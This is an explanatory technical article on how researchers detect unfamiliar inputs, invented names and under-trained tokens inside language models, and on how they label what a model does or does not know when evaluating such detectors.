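# Detecting unfamiliar tokens and names inside language models, and whether the detectors track missing knowledge

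## Four ways an input can be unfamiliar to a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which look different when the input is unusual, such as a string that rarely occurs in the training text, a typo, or an invented name. Researchers can detect some of these differences and would like to use them as warnings before the model answers, because a model that lacks a fact will often give a fluent wrong answer (a hallucination). But an input can be unusual in several ways, and only some of them involve a missing fact. The four prompts below are examples of these different ways.

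The first is a request for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to repeat the string "ForCanBeConverted". Before the model processes any text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model handles as single units. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and "ForCanBeConverted" (with a space in front) is one. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists it among the under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in the model's training text. Such tokens exist because developers usually fit the tokenizer separately on a smaller body of text, which can contain many user names or scraps of code that rarely appear in the main training text. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two unrelated models that both use the tokenizer from the older GPT-2.

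The second prompt is "Michael Joordan played the sport of". The surname has one extra letter, but the training text contains plenty of information about Michael Jordan.

In the third, "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", every word is common and correctly spelled, but the player is made up. Both "Michael Joordan" and "Wilson Brown" come from *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of known and unknown names by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024).

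The fourth prompt is "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and neither the name nor its spelling is unusual. The model continues with "Chicago", but the right answer is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* to illustrate errors that come from a strong association. Obama's name and Chicago appear together very often in training text.

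| Input | Unusual surface form? | Unfamiliar entity? | Missing fact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ForCanBeConverted" | Yes | No entity involved | No fact requested |
| "Michael Joordan" | Yes | No, if the model gets past the typo | Probably not |
| "Wilson Brown" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obama, born in "Chicago" | No | No | Yes, if rewording does not help |

Surface form here means how something is written: its spelling, length, division into tokens, and surrounding sentence template. An entity is a named thing, such as a person, film, city or song. Familiarity is how strongly the model's internal state marks an input or a name as seen before. Because it is a property of the activations, researchers can measure it without asking the model any questions.

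A knowledge gap is a specific fact that the model cannot supply, however the question is worded. A single wrong answer does not establish a gap, because another wording may get the right answer. If a model gets Obama's birthplace wrong under one wording but answers "Honolulu" when asked "What is Barack Obama's birthplace?", it has stored the fact, and the first wording failed to bring it out.

"Wilson Brown" is an invented player, so he has no birth date for the model to know, and the right response is to say so. A real but obscure person does have a birth date, but the model doesn't know it. The two cases may well look alike inside the model.

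### Why "out-of-distribution" is a matter of degree

In machine learning, inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes traditional OOD detection as spotting test samples of a kind that the training data did not contain. For a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal, a photograph of a lorry is clearly OOD. The boundary is less clear for a model trained on a large part of the web, which contains typos, invented characters, half-finished code and most of the world's written languages, so nearly any input resembles something in the training text.

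The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says that broad training data gives the models some protection, but that performance can fall abruptly under a severe shift, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language models have a particular complication because their inputs are not independent of the model: users adapt their prompts to the outputs they get, and examples in a prompt can adapt the model to a task on the spot.

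One way to avoid the definitional problem is to train a model on data that the researchers fully control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 variant with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no misspellings. They made every character its own token so that a typo could not change how the tokenizer split a word. Misspelled words are therefore out-of-distribution for this model, and researchers can control how far out-of-distribution an input is by changing the share of words that are misspelled.

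In ordinary models, it is harder to relate accuracy to an input's distance from the training data. Suresh and colleagues put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. With only 5% of the words misspelled, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% correct, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. With three in four words misspelled, GPT-4o mini fell only to 68.8%, so more than half of that loss had already occurred at 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy falls in step with distance from the training data. The early drop is also strange because text with occasional typos must be among the most common kinds of text on the web.

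So for these models, OOD is best understood as the degree to which an input differs from the training text. "ForCanBeConverted" differs a lot, and the Obama sentence differs about as little as a sentence can. Yet of the two, the Obama sentence is the one where the model may be missing a fact.

### How a model recalls a fact

To see where a warning signal could come from, one needs a rough picture of what happens between the prompt and the answer. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network), which works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector they read. In the notation of Geva, Bastings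 and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ that of the MLP. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. In Llama 3.1 8B it consists of 4,096 numbers at every token position. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector at the final position after the last layer.

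*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of how a model connects "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP there combines the two names and adds "basketball" to the residual stream. Another attention head carries that to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

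Cheang and colleagues summarise the general account in three steps. Early layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention in the middle layers carries the result to the final position, and upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt calls for. The account rests on experiments by Geva and colleagues, who describe the second step differently. In their version, the relation ("was born in the city of") travels to the final position, where the model uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. In both versions, the facts gather at the last token of the name before anything reaches the answer, which is why so many detectors read the activations at that token.

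Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each. They translated the vector at the subject's last token back into vocabulary words. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". In the intermediate and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%, so the enrichment comes mostly from the MLPs. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens across a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct answer dropped by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the final position had the answer as its top word.

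This is good evidence for a mechanism, but it covers only successful recall, because Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models answered correctly. Evidence about what happens when recall fails has to come from other work.

Later studies have also bent the picture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the early MLPs dominant in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers the name's vector has to pass through before the model can answer. On average the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But the necessary layers did not always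 form an unbroken run, and for roughly four facts in five the search turned up a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job. (Whether the models use these backups in an ordinary run, Hochman and colleagues could not tell.)

Not all the information a model uses to recall a fact passes through the name. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes recent work as showing that several mechanisms make contributions that add together. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on a year, and found one route through the subject's last token and a parallel route in which the final position picked up the year directly. A detector that reads only the name misses what the second route contributes.

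Still, we can use the three-step account to predict where each of the four prompts should go wrong. The problem with "ForCanBeConverted" should start in the embedding table, before any layer runs. For "Michael Joordan", the early layers have to assemble the usual representation of Jordan from unusual pieces, and if they succeed, the remaining steps can proceed normally. For "Wilson Brown", the early layers have almost no information to load. For Obama, enrichment presumably happens in full, but the upper layers extract the wrong city. If so, a detector that responds to the amount of enrichment will not flag the Obama prompt, even if it works well on Wilson Brown.

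### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The simplest detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher collects prompts with labels, such as "the model answered correctly" and "the model answered wrongly", records the residual-stream vector $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that the score $w \cdot x + c$ is high for one label and low for the other. Cheang and colleagues describe this kind of linear probe as a common choice for detecting hallucinations from hidden states.

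Probes are easy to train, and they score well often enough to warrant suspicion. A probe learns to use whatever separates the two labels. If the unknown names in the training set happen to be longer than the known ones, or split into more tokens, the probe can score well by measuring length. Testing on new names from the same source will not reveal this problem, because those names have the same difference in length.

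A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is how strongly it is active on this token (zero or more, and for most $j$ exactly zero), and $b$ is a constant bias vector. A direction together with its activation is a latent. Training minimises

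$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{(sparsity penalty)}$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used penalize the number of active latents, whereas those of Suresh and colleagues penalize the sum of the activations. An SAE has many more latents than there are numbers in the vector it describes. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, Suresh and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 latents.

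After training, the researcher looks for latents that are active on one group of inputs and inactive on another, and gives them names such as "unknown entity". This selection step reintroduces labels, and with them the risk of picking a latent that tracks length or spelling. The name is also an interpretation, since the latent is only a direction that helped to compress activations. Suresh and colleagues point out that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different sets of latents.

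A probe or a latent can show that information is present in the stream. To find out whether it does anything there, researchers use steering: they add a direction to the residual stream during a run,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and watch how the output changes. If the model starts declining questions that it used to answer, the direction has a causal effect on declining. A random direction of the same size makes a sensible control, because a hard enough push in any direction will disturb a model. The pushes can be very hard. Ferrando and colleagues chose strengths of around twice the length of the residual-stream vector itself, so a steering result shows what the direction can do, which may be more than it does when nobody interferes.

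### What a detector's score means

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

Suppose a detector scores ten prompts. The model lacks the fact needed for four of them, which score 9, 8, 6 and 3. It has the fact for the other six, which score 7, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Pairing each prompt in the first group with each in the second gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The prompts scored 9 and 8 each score higher than all six in the second group, the one scored 6 scores higher than five of them, and the one scored 3 scores higher than three. The prompt with the missing fact therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which is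 an AUROC of 0.83.

Using the detector requires choosing a threshold. If it fires at 6 and above, it fires on four prompts. The fact is missing in three of them, so 75% of the alarms are correct. However, missing facts made up 40% of that small set. If they make up 5% in real use, and the detector still catches three quarters of them and wrongly fires on one in six of the other prompts, then 50 of every 1,000 prompts have a missing fact and the detector catches about 38. It also fires on about 158 of the remaining 950, so about 19% of the alarms are correct, although the AUROC is unchanged.

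Evaluating any of these detectors therefore requires measuring two things. The first is the probability that the model lacks a fact when the detector fires, given the rate of missing facts expected in use. The second is how much of the firing the input's surface form explains. Measuring the second requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. One compares known and unknown names matched for length, spelling pattern and token count, so that only the model's knowledge differs. Another compares the same well-known name with and without a typo, so that, as far as possible, only the surface form differs.

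The two parts can give very different results for the same detector. If most of the unknown names in a test set are also oddly spelled, a pure typo detector will have a high $P(G \mid D)$ on that set but be useless on Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that is active on unknown names, and their examples include both "Wilson Brown" and "Michael Joordan". The model may treat Joordan as someone it doesn't know, in which case the latent is working correctly. Or the latent may respond to anything that doesn't match a stored name, including typos. Those two prompts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

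## How researchers decide what a model does not know

To compute a detector's AUROC, researchers first have to decide which facts the model is missing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) call measuring a model's knowledge an open problem because there is no ground truth to check a method against. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the ground truth. If a substitute is systematically wrong, a detector can get a high score by reproducing its errors.

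### Labels that come from outside the model

The surest way to get a question that a model can't answer is to make up its subject. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions, of which 750 concern people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works that do not exist. No answer to these can be correct, so the label "the model lacks this fact" is nearly always right. (Nearly, because an invented name can match a real one. There are surely people called Wilson Brown, and some of them may play a sport.)

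Invented names have a weakness as a test: the model has no facts about the person, but the name is also new to it, and a detector could respond to either. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts in their experiments because such facts may behave differently from real ones. A model that declined every question would also get a perfect score on invented names. Şenol and colleagues could rule this out for another set of questions, for which they had blacked out the answer in a supplied document. The models declined to answer 96.6% of these questions, and answered 99.2% correctly once the researchers restored the missing text. The researchers ran no matched control for the invented names.

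Another source of labels is the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. A company founded after the cutoff is much like an invented name. An event after the cutoff can be more useful because it may involve a familiar country or politician, so that only the fact is missing. Şenol and colleagues included 750 questions about such events. Across all 14 models, 4.8% of the responses were correct and unqualified, presumably because some events are easy to guess. Developers also don't always publish the cutoff, so the researchers had to use a cautious latest possible date for DeepSeek V4.

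Real but obscure facts are harder to label. Researchers often use popularity as a shortcut, assuming that the model doesn't know names whose Wikipedia pages get few views. But page views measure how often people look someone up, which is only loosely related to how much text about that person was in the training data. Page views also don't separate well-known facts about a person from obscure ones, such as the birthplace of a famous footballer's grandmother, which the model may never have seen.

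Researchers who assume that a model doesn't know obscure facts will sometimes be wrong. For 750 questions in the same benchmark, Şenol and colleagues chose obscure but documented facts that they expected the models to have trouble with. The models still gave correct, unqualified answers 23.6% of the time, so labelling all of these facts as gaps would be wrong in almost one case in four, before counting correct answers that came with a hedge. The figure is approximate because a rule-based program sorted the responses, and it agreed only moderately with human coders (a kappa of 0.41 on four response types, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

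Most developers don't release their training text, but when one does, researchers can search it for relevant facts. For a question about an athlete's birthplace, they can count the documents that mention both the athlete and the town. A count of zero is fairly good evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge. But the search misses documents that use nicknames, translations or alternative spellings, and it includes documents about namesakes. Even an accurate count can mislead, because the model may have retained nothing from a page that appeared three times in training, or it may infer a fact that no page stated, such as a nationality from a surname.

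Page views and invented names also give every model the same label, even though models differ in which real facts they know. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of similar size, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in pairs. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair reliably answered, both reliably answered about 80% on TriviaQA and about 60% on Natural Questions, two standard question sets, so a label made for Llama will often be wrong for Gemma.

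### A larger model as the stand-in

An older approach needs no questions. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) began by distinguishing two reasons a model can be uncertain. It may be missing a fact, as when it is uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one right continuation. It may also be uncertain because many continuations are fine, as after "Vänern is", and in that case uncertainty is appropriate.

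To separate the two cases, they ran ordinary text through a small model and a large one from the same family, such as LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as it spreads its bets. They took tokens where the small model was uncertain. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the large model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled the token as having no single right continuation.

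A linear probe on the activations of LLaMA 7B predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's own entropy. The same probe reached 0.79 on code, which it had not seen in training. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the two groups for the token just before the prediction, so the probe could not score well just by learning, for example, that unpredictable words tend to follow a full stop. These scores come from an easier version of the task, which leaves out tokens where the large model was moderately uncertain. With those included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

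The labels are wrong when neither model knows the fact, because both are then uncertain and the token is grouped with those that have no single right continuation. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this noise. The large model can also be confident and wrong. The labels also depend on which large model is available, so a better one would change the small model's labeled gaps even if the small model stayed the same.

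### Asking the same question 170 times

The most direct method is to ask the model. Gekhman and colleagues did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model not yet trained to follow instructions, using questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked each question with ten different sets of four example questions of the same kind placed before it. For each set, they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per fact to sort the facts into four grades.

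| Grade | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

To check the grades, the researchers trained the model further on other questions and then tested it. Whatever mix of facts they trained it on, it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They also tried P(True), a method that takes less computation: they show the model the correct answer and measure the probability it gives to "True". When they used P(True) to pick out the same number of unknown facts, the model later answered far more of them correctly. The Unknown grade was also less reliable with fewer than ten sets of examples, so the large number of runs seems to help.

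The grades still contain errors. One example of a WeaklyKnown fact is that Scott McGrew is a journalist. The model's greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", and "Journalist" appeared among the sampled answers. The model could have produced it by luck, since it had 160 tries and the list of common occupations is fairly short. Conversely, the model might know the answer to the Unknown example, "Where is Benedict located?" The listed answer is Hubbard County, but several American states have a Benedict. Gekhman and colleagues also graded by exact match, so "Minnesota" would count as wrong even though Hubbard County is in Minnesota.

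The ten prompts contain different examples but the same wording of the question. An Unknown grade therefore shows only that the model failed repeatedly on that wording, which does not match what "gap" ought to mean.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues used a smaller version of the same method, with one greedy answer and five sampled ones. They labelled a case as ignorance if none of the six answers was correct, and counted the fact as known if all six were. They then tried to get the model to answer wrongly about the facts it knew. They dropped cases with one to five correct answers.

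Small changes to a prompt were enough to make models get known facts wrong. Gemma 2 9B correctly gave "pentahedron" as the name of a solid with five flat faces. When the researchers added an instruction to be factual and precise, plus one worked example, it said "pentagon". They also tried questions in the voice of a made-up character, a story about a struggling student called Bob, and prompts that opened with three wrong answers to other questions. The models got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt.

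The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact has to look it up or decline to answer, while a better prompt may be enough to fix an error on a known fact. When Simhi and colleagues put another instruction to be factual before the failing prompts, it fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. They attribute those few fixes to wrong labels, since an instruction can't supply a missing fact.

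Ignorance and errors on known facts also look somewhat different inside the model. A linear classifier on the activations sorted cases into correct answers, ignorance and errors on known facts. It was right about 50% of the time under the milder prompts and 60% to 70% under the prompts with wrong answers, compared with 33% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, and the test left out the hard middle cases, such as facts the model gets right two times out of six, which a detector would also face in ordinary use.

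### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report in *Inside-Out* that a model can know a fact even when it answers the question wrongly 1,000 times. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them as correct or incorrect. If the answer listed in the dataset was not among the samples, they added it to the candidates.

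They then defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

which is close to an AUROC for a single question. Some of their scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. The other was a linear probe on its activations after it had read the question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

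One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. Of the eight possible pairings of the two correct candidates with the four incorrect ones, the output probabilities ranked three correctly and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The result is ambiguous, because a probe that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would do just as well.

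The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 7.2% of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer and gave the right one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. By that measure, the model contains the answer to roughly one in eight of the questions that sampling would label as unknown. Part of this result could be an artefact, because the researchers took the correct answers to these questions from a dataset, and those may differ in form from the answers the model wrote. They also used only one wording per question, and the model might have produced some of these answers if the question had been worded differently.

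Most errors in larger models may come from failing to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. The same models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they could think first. These failures depended on the direction of the question and the popularity of the fact. Models have more trouble recalling unpopular facts even when they have stored them, so low page views may be better at predicting a failure to recall a fact than a failure to store it.

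Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, found something similar with ordinary nouns in three small models. He asked each model to name an object from its description, and separately tested whether it could pick the object's description out of four. Phi-3-mini gave clear results for 183 of the 200 objects. It failed to name 45 of these, but still picked the right description for 39 of the 45. SmolLM2-1.7B did so for 33 of the 38 objects it failed to name. A naming test alone would have marked the objects that the models failed to name but matched to the right description as unknown.

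Cárdenas Piepereit also copied the activations from each description into a neutral prompt. This raised the probability of the right name, but by less for objects that the models had failed to name, which suggests that the information about those objects was weaker rather than absent. Another test compared how similar the activations for a description and its paraphrase were when naming succeeded and when it failed. With failed naming, the similarity was no lower in Phi-3-mini and lower in SmolLM2, though not robustly. The Qwen2-0.5B result was inconclusive.

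### One question, four labels

Suppose a researcher wants to label whether a small model knows which town a Finnish javelin thrower was born in. The thrower is real but obscure, having come eleventh at a championship in the 1970s. She was born in Kokkola. The numbers below are made up, but none is unusual.

| Recipe | What the researcher finds | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page views | 15 views a month | Unknown |
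| Corpus count | 3 training documents mention both her and Kokkola | Known |
| 170 answers | 0 of 10 greedy and 2 of 160 sampled answers are correct | WeaklyKnown |
| Larger model | It spreads its probability over several Finnish towns | No single right answer |

The number of samples also matters. If the model says "Kokkola" in 2 of 160 samples, five samples will miss it about 94% of the time, so Simhi and colleagues' lighter method would usually label the same fact as unknown to the model.

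The two correct samples could reflect knowledge or luck. To find out, a researcher can ask the same question about an invented Finnish javelin thrower. If the model answers "Kokkola" about as often for her, it is guessing among Finnish towns. Two "Kokkola" answers for the real athlete and none for the invented one would still be weak evidence, so the comparison needs many more than 160 samples. The researcher should also reword the question, and offer Kokkola in a list of towns in case the model can recognise an answer that it doesn't produce.

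### Matching the label to the claim

Invented names are a good test of whether a detector recognises unfamiliar names, as long as the familiar names in the test match them in length and spelling. A high score is then evidence that the detector tracks familiarity. It does not establish that the detector would detect a missing fact about someone famous, because the test contains no such cases.

To support a claim about knowledge gaps, researchers need to label individual facts by asking the same model about each one repeatedly and in several wordings. Page views and corpus counts can help them choose which facts to ask about, but can't replace the model's answers. Labeling a whole name, as Ferrando and colleagues do based on how many of its attributes the model gets right, isn't enough either, because a model can know an athlete's sport but not her birthplace. The test should also include facts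 that the model gets right only sometimes, because they will come up when the detector is used.

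## Finding tokens the model hardly saw in training

Under-trained tokens such as "ForCanBeConverted" come from differences between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges a frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

A tokenizer can create such a token from very little text. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens to their source. Several long ones came from a single document that illustrated long Java variable names with run-together "lorem ipsum". BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. GPT-2's tokenizer created "TheNitrome" while building "TheNitromeFan", a user name, and almost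 always merges it into the longer token.

GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B both use a tokenizer fitted on the Pile, a large public text collection. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile, while OLMo was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo tested the thousand or so most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed about 1% of them in GPT-NeoX and about 18% in OLMo.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*) found these tokens by accident while grouping GPT tokens by their embeddings and looking up the token nearest the centre of each group. The same strange strings kept turning up, many of them close to the centre of the whole vocabulary. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, and gave the few thousand doubtful cases to ChatGPT. This left 374 problem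 tokens, of which they called about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group consists largely of word endings such as "ignty", which the model has plainly seen in training, but hardly ever on its own. ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty".

*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traced "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and related tokens to the code behind a shopping website, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" to a Reddit user. Willison (2023) noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL", and that the token probably comes from the name of a user with more than 163,000 posts in a Reddit forum about counting.

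### Reading under-training from the weights

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow, and the model can fail for reasons other than having rarely seen the token in training. Land and Bartolo therefore start with the tokenizer and the weights, and prompt the model only at the end.

The first step is to sort the vocabulary. Some tokens hold only part of a character's bytes, so they can't be displayed as text. Others are unreachable, meaning that no ordinary input produces them. A researcher can find these by turning each token into text and running the tokenizer on that text to see if a different token comes back. Land and Bartolo set both kinds aside because they can't put them into a test prompt.

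The second step is to compute an indicator of under-training for each remaining token. Which indicator works depends on how the model stores its embeddings. A model uses an embedding table, $E_{\text{in}}$, for its input and an output table, $E_{\text{out}}$, to turn the final vector into a score for each possible next token. These tables are separate in an untied model, while a tied model uses the same table for both.

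In an untied model, a token's row in $E_{\text{in}}$ gets a learning update only when the token appears in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step. The row of an unseen token therefore drifts towards zero, or stays at its small starting value if there is no decay. The indicator is simply the length of the row,

$$\lVert E_{\text{in},i} \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k E_{\text{in},i,k}^2}$$

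and a short row is suspicious.

This doesn't work for a tied model, because training changes every row of $E_{\text{out}}$ at every step. Each step lowers the scores of all the tokens that were not the right continuation, so tokens that are never right get pushed in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo use this shared direction. They average the $E_{\text{out}}$ rows of some entries known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers add for later use, to get a reference vector, $u_{\text{ref}}$.

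They then measure the cosine distance between this average and each token's row:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out},i} \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert E_{\text{out},i} \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If $u_{\text{ref}}$ were (3, 4), a token at (4, 3) would have a distance of 0.04 and look under-trained, while one at (4, −3) would have a distance of 1.

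The third step is to test the candidate tokens with prompts. Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens that look most under-trained and put each into three prompts that make copying easy, one of which shows the same string repeated many times. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1% in all three prompts.

OLMo's developers shared counts of how often each token occurred in training, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators directly. All the indicators correlated closely with the counts, for both common and rare tokens. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens, they confirmed 191 as under-trained, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%, so the smaller test misses few.

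The indicators depend on training details that developers often leave undocumented. For example, the first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the length of a token's input row was not a useful indicator, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output table.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
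| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Vocabulary size only partly explains how many under-trained tokens a model has. Command R+ has about eight times as many tokens as Llama 2 but fewer than four times as many confirmed as under-trained. Gemma 2B and 7B share a vocabulary, so the difference in their counts must come from training or from how well each model copies an unfamiliar string. The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the tokens tested were confirmed and the under-trained ones are unlikely to stop exactly at the 2% cutoff.

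### Newer methods and much larger counts

The cosine indicator requires someone to find unused tokens for the reference. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, avoids this by adding dummy tokens that never occur in the training data. It compares two small Llama models whose vocabularies share their first 90%. For the last 10%, one tokenizer kept merging pieces of words and the other switched to sequences of several words. The multi-word version had far fewer tokens close to the dummies, which fits with word fragments being a major source of tokens the model hardly saw in training.

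Tokens can also have unusual positions in the output table because they were too common in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses the table without running the model, and attributes some prominent clusters of objectionable vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B to such overly common strings. A detector that flags any unusual row would mix these strings with under-trained tokens, which is a reason to measure distance from known unused tokens instead.

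Recent behavioural counts are far higher than Land and Bartolo's. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. It calls a token a "glitch token" if the model fails any of the three tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had 29,451 glitch tokens, or 11.9% of its vocabulary, and Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026, or 17.2%. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about twenty times the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

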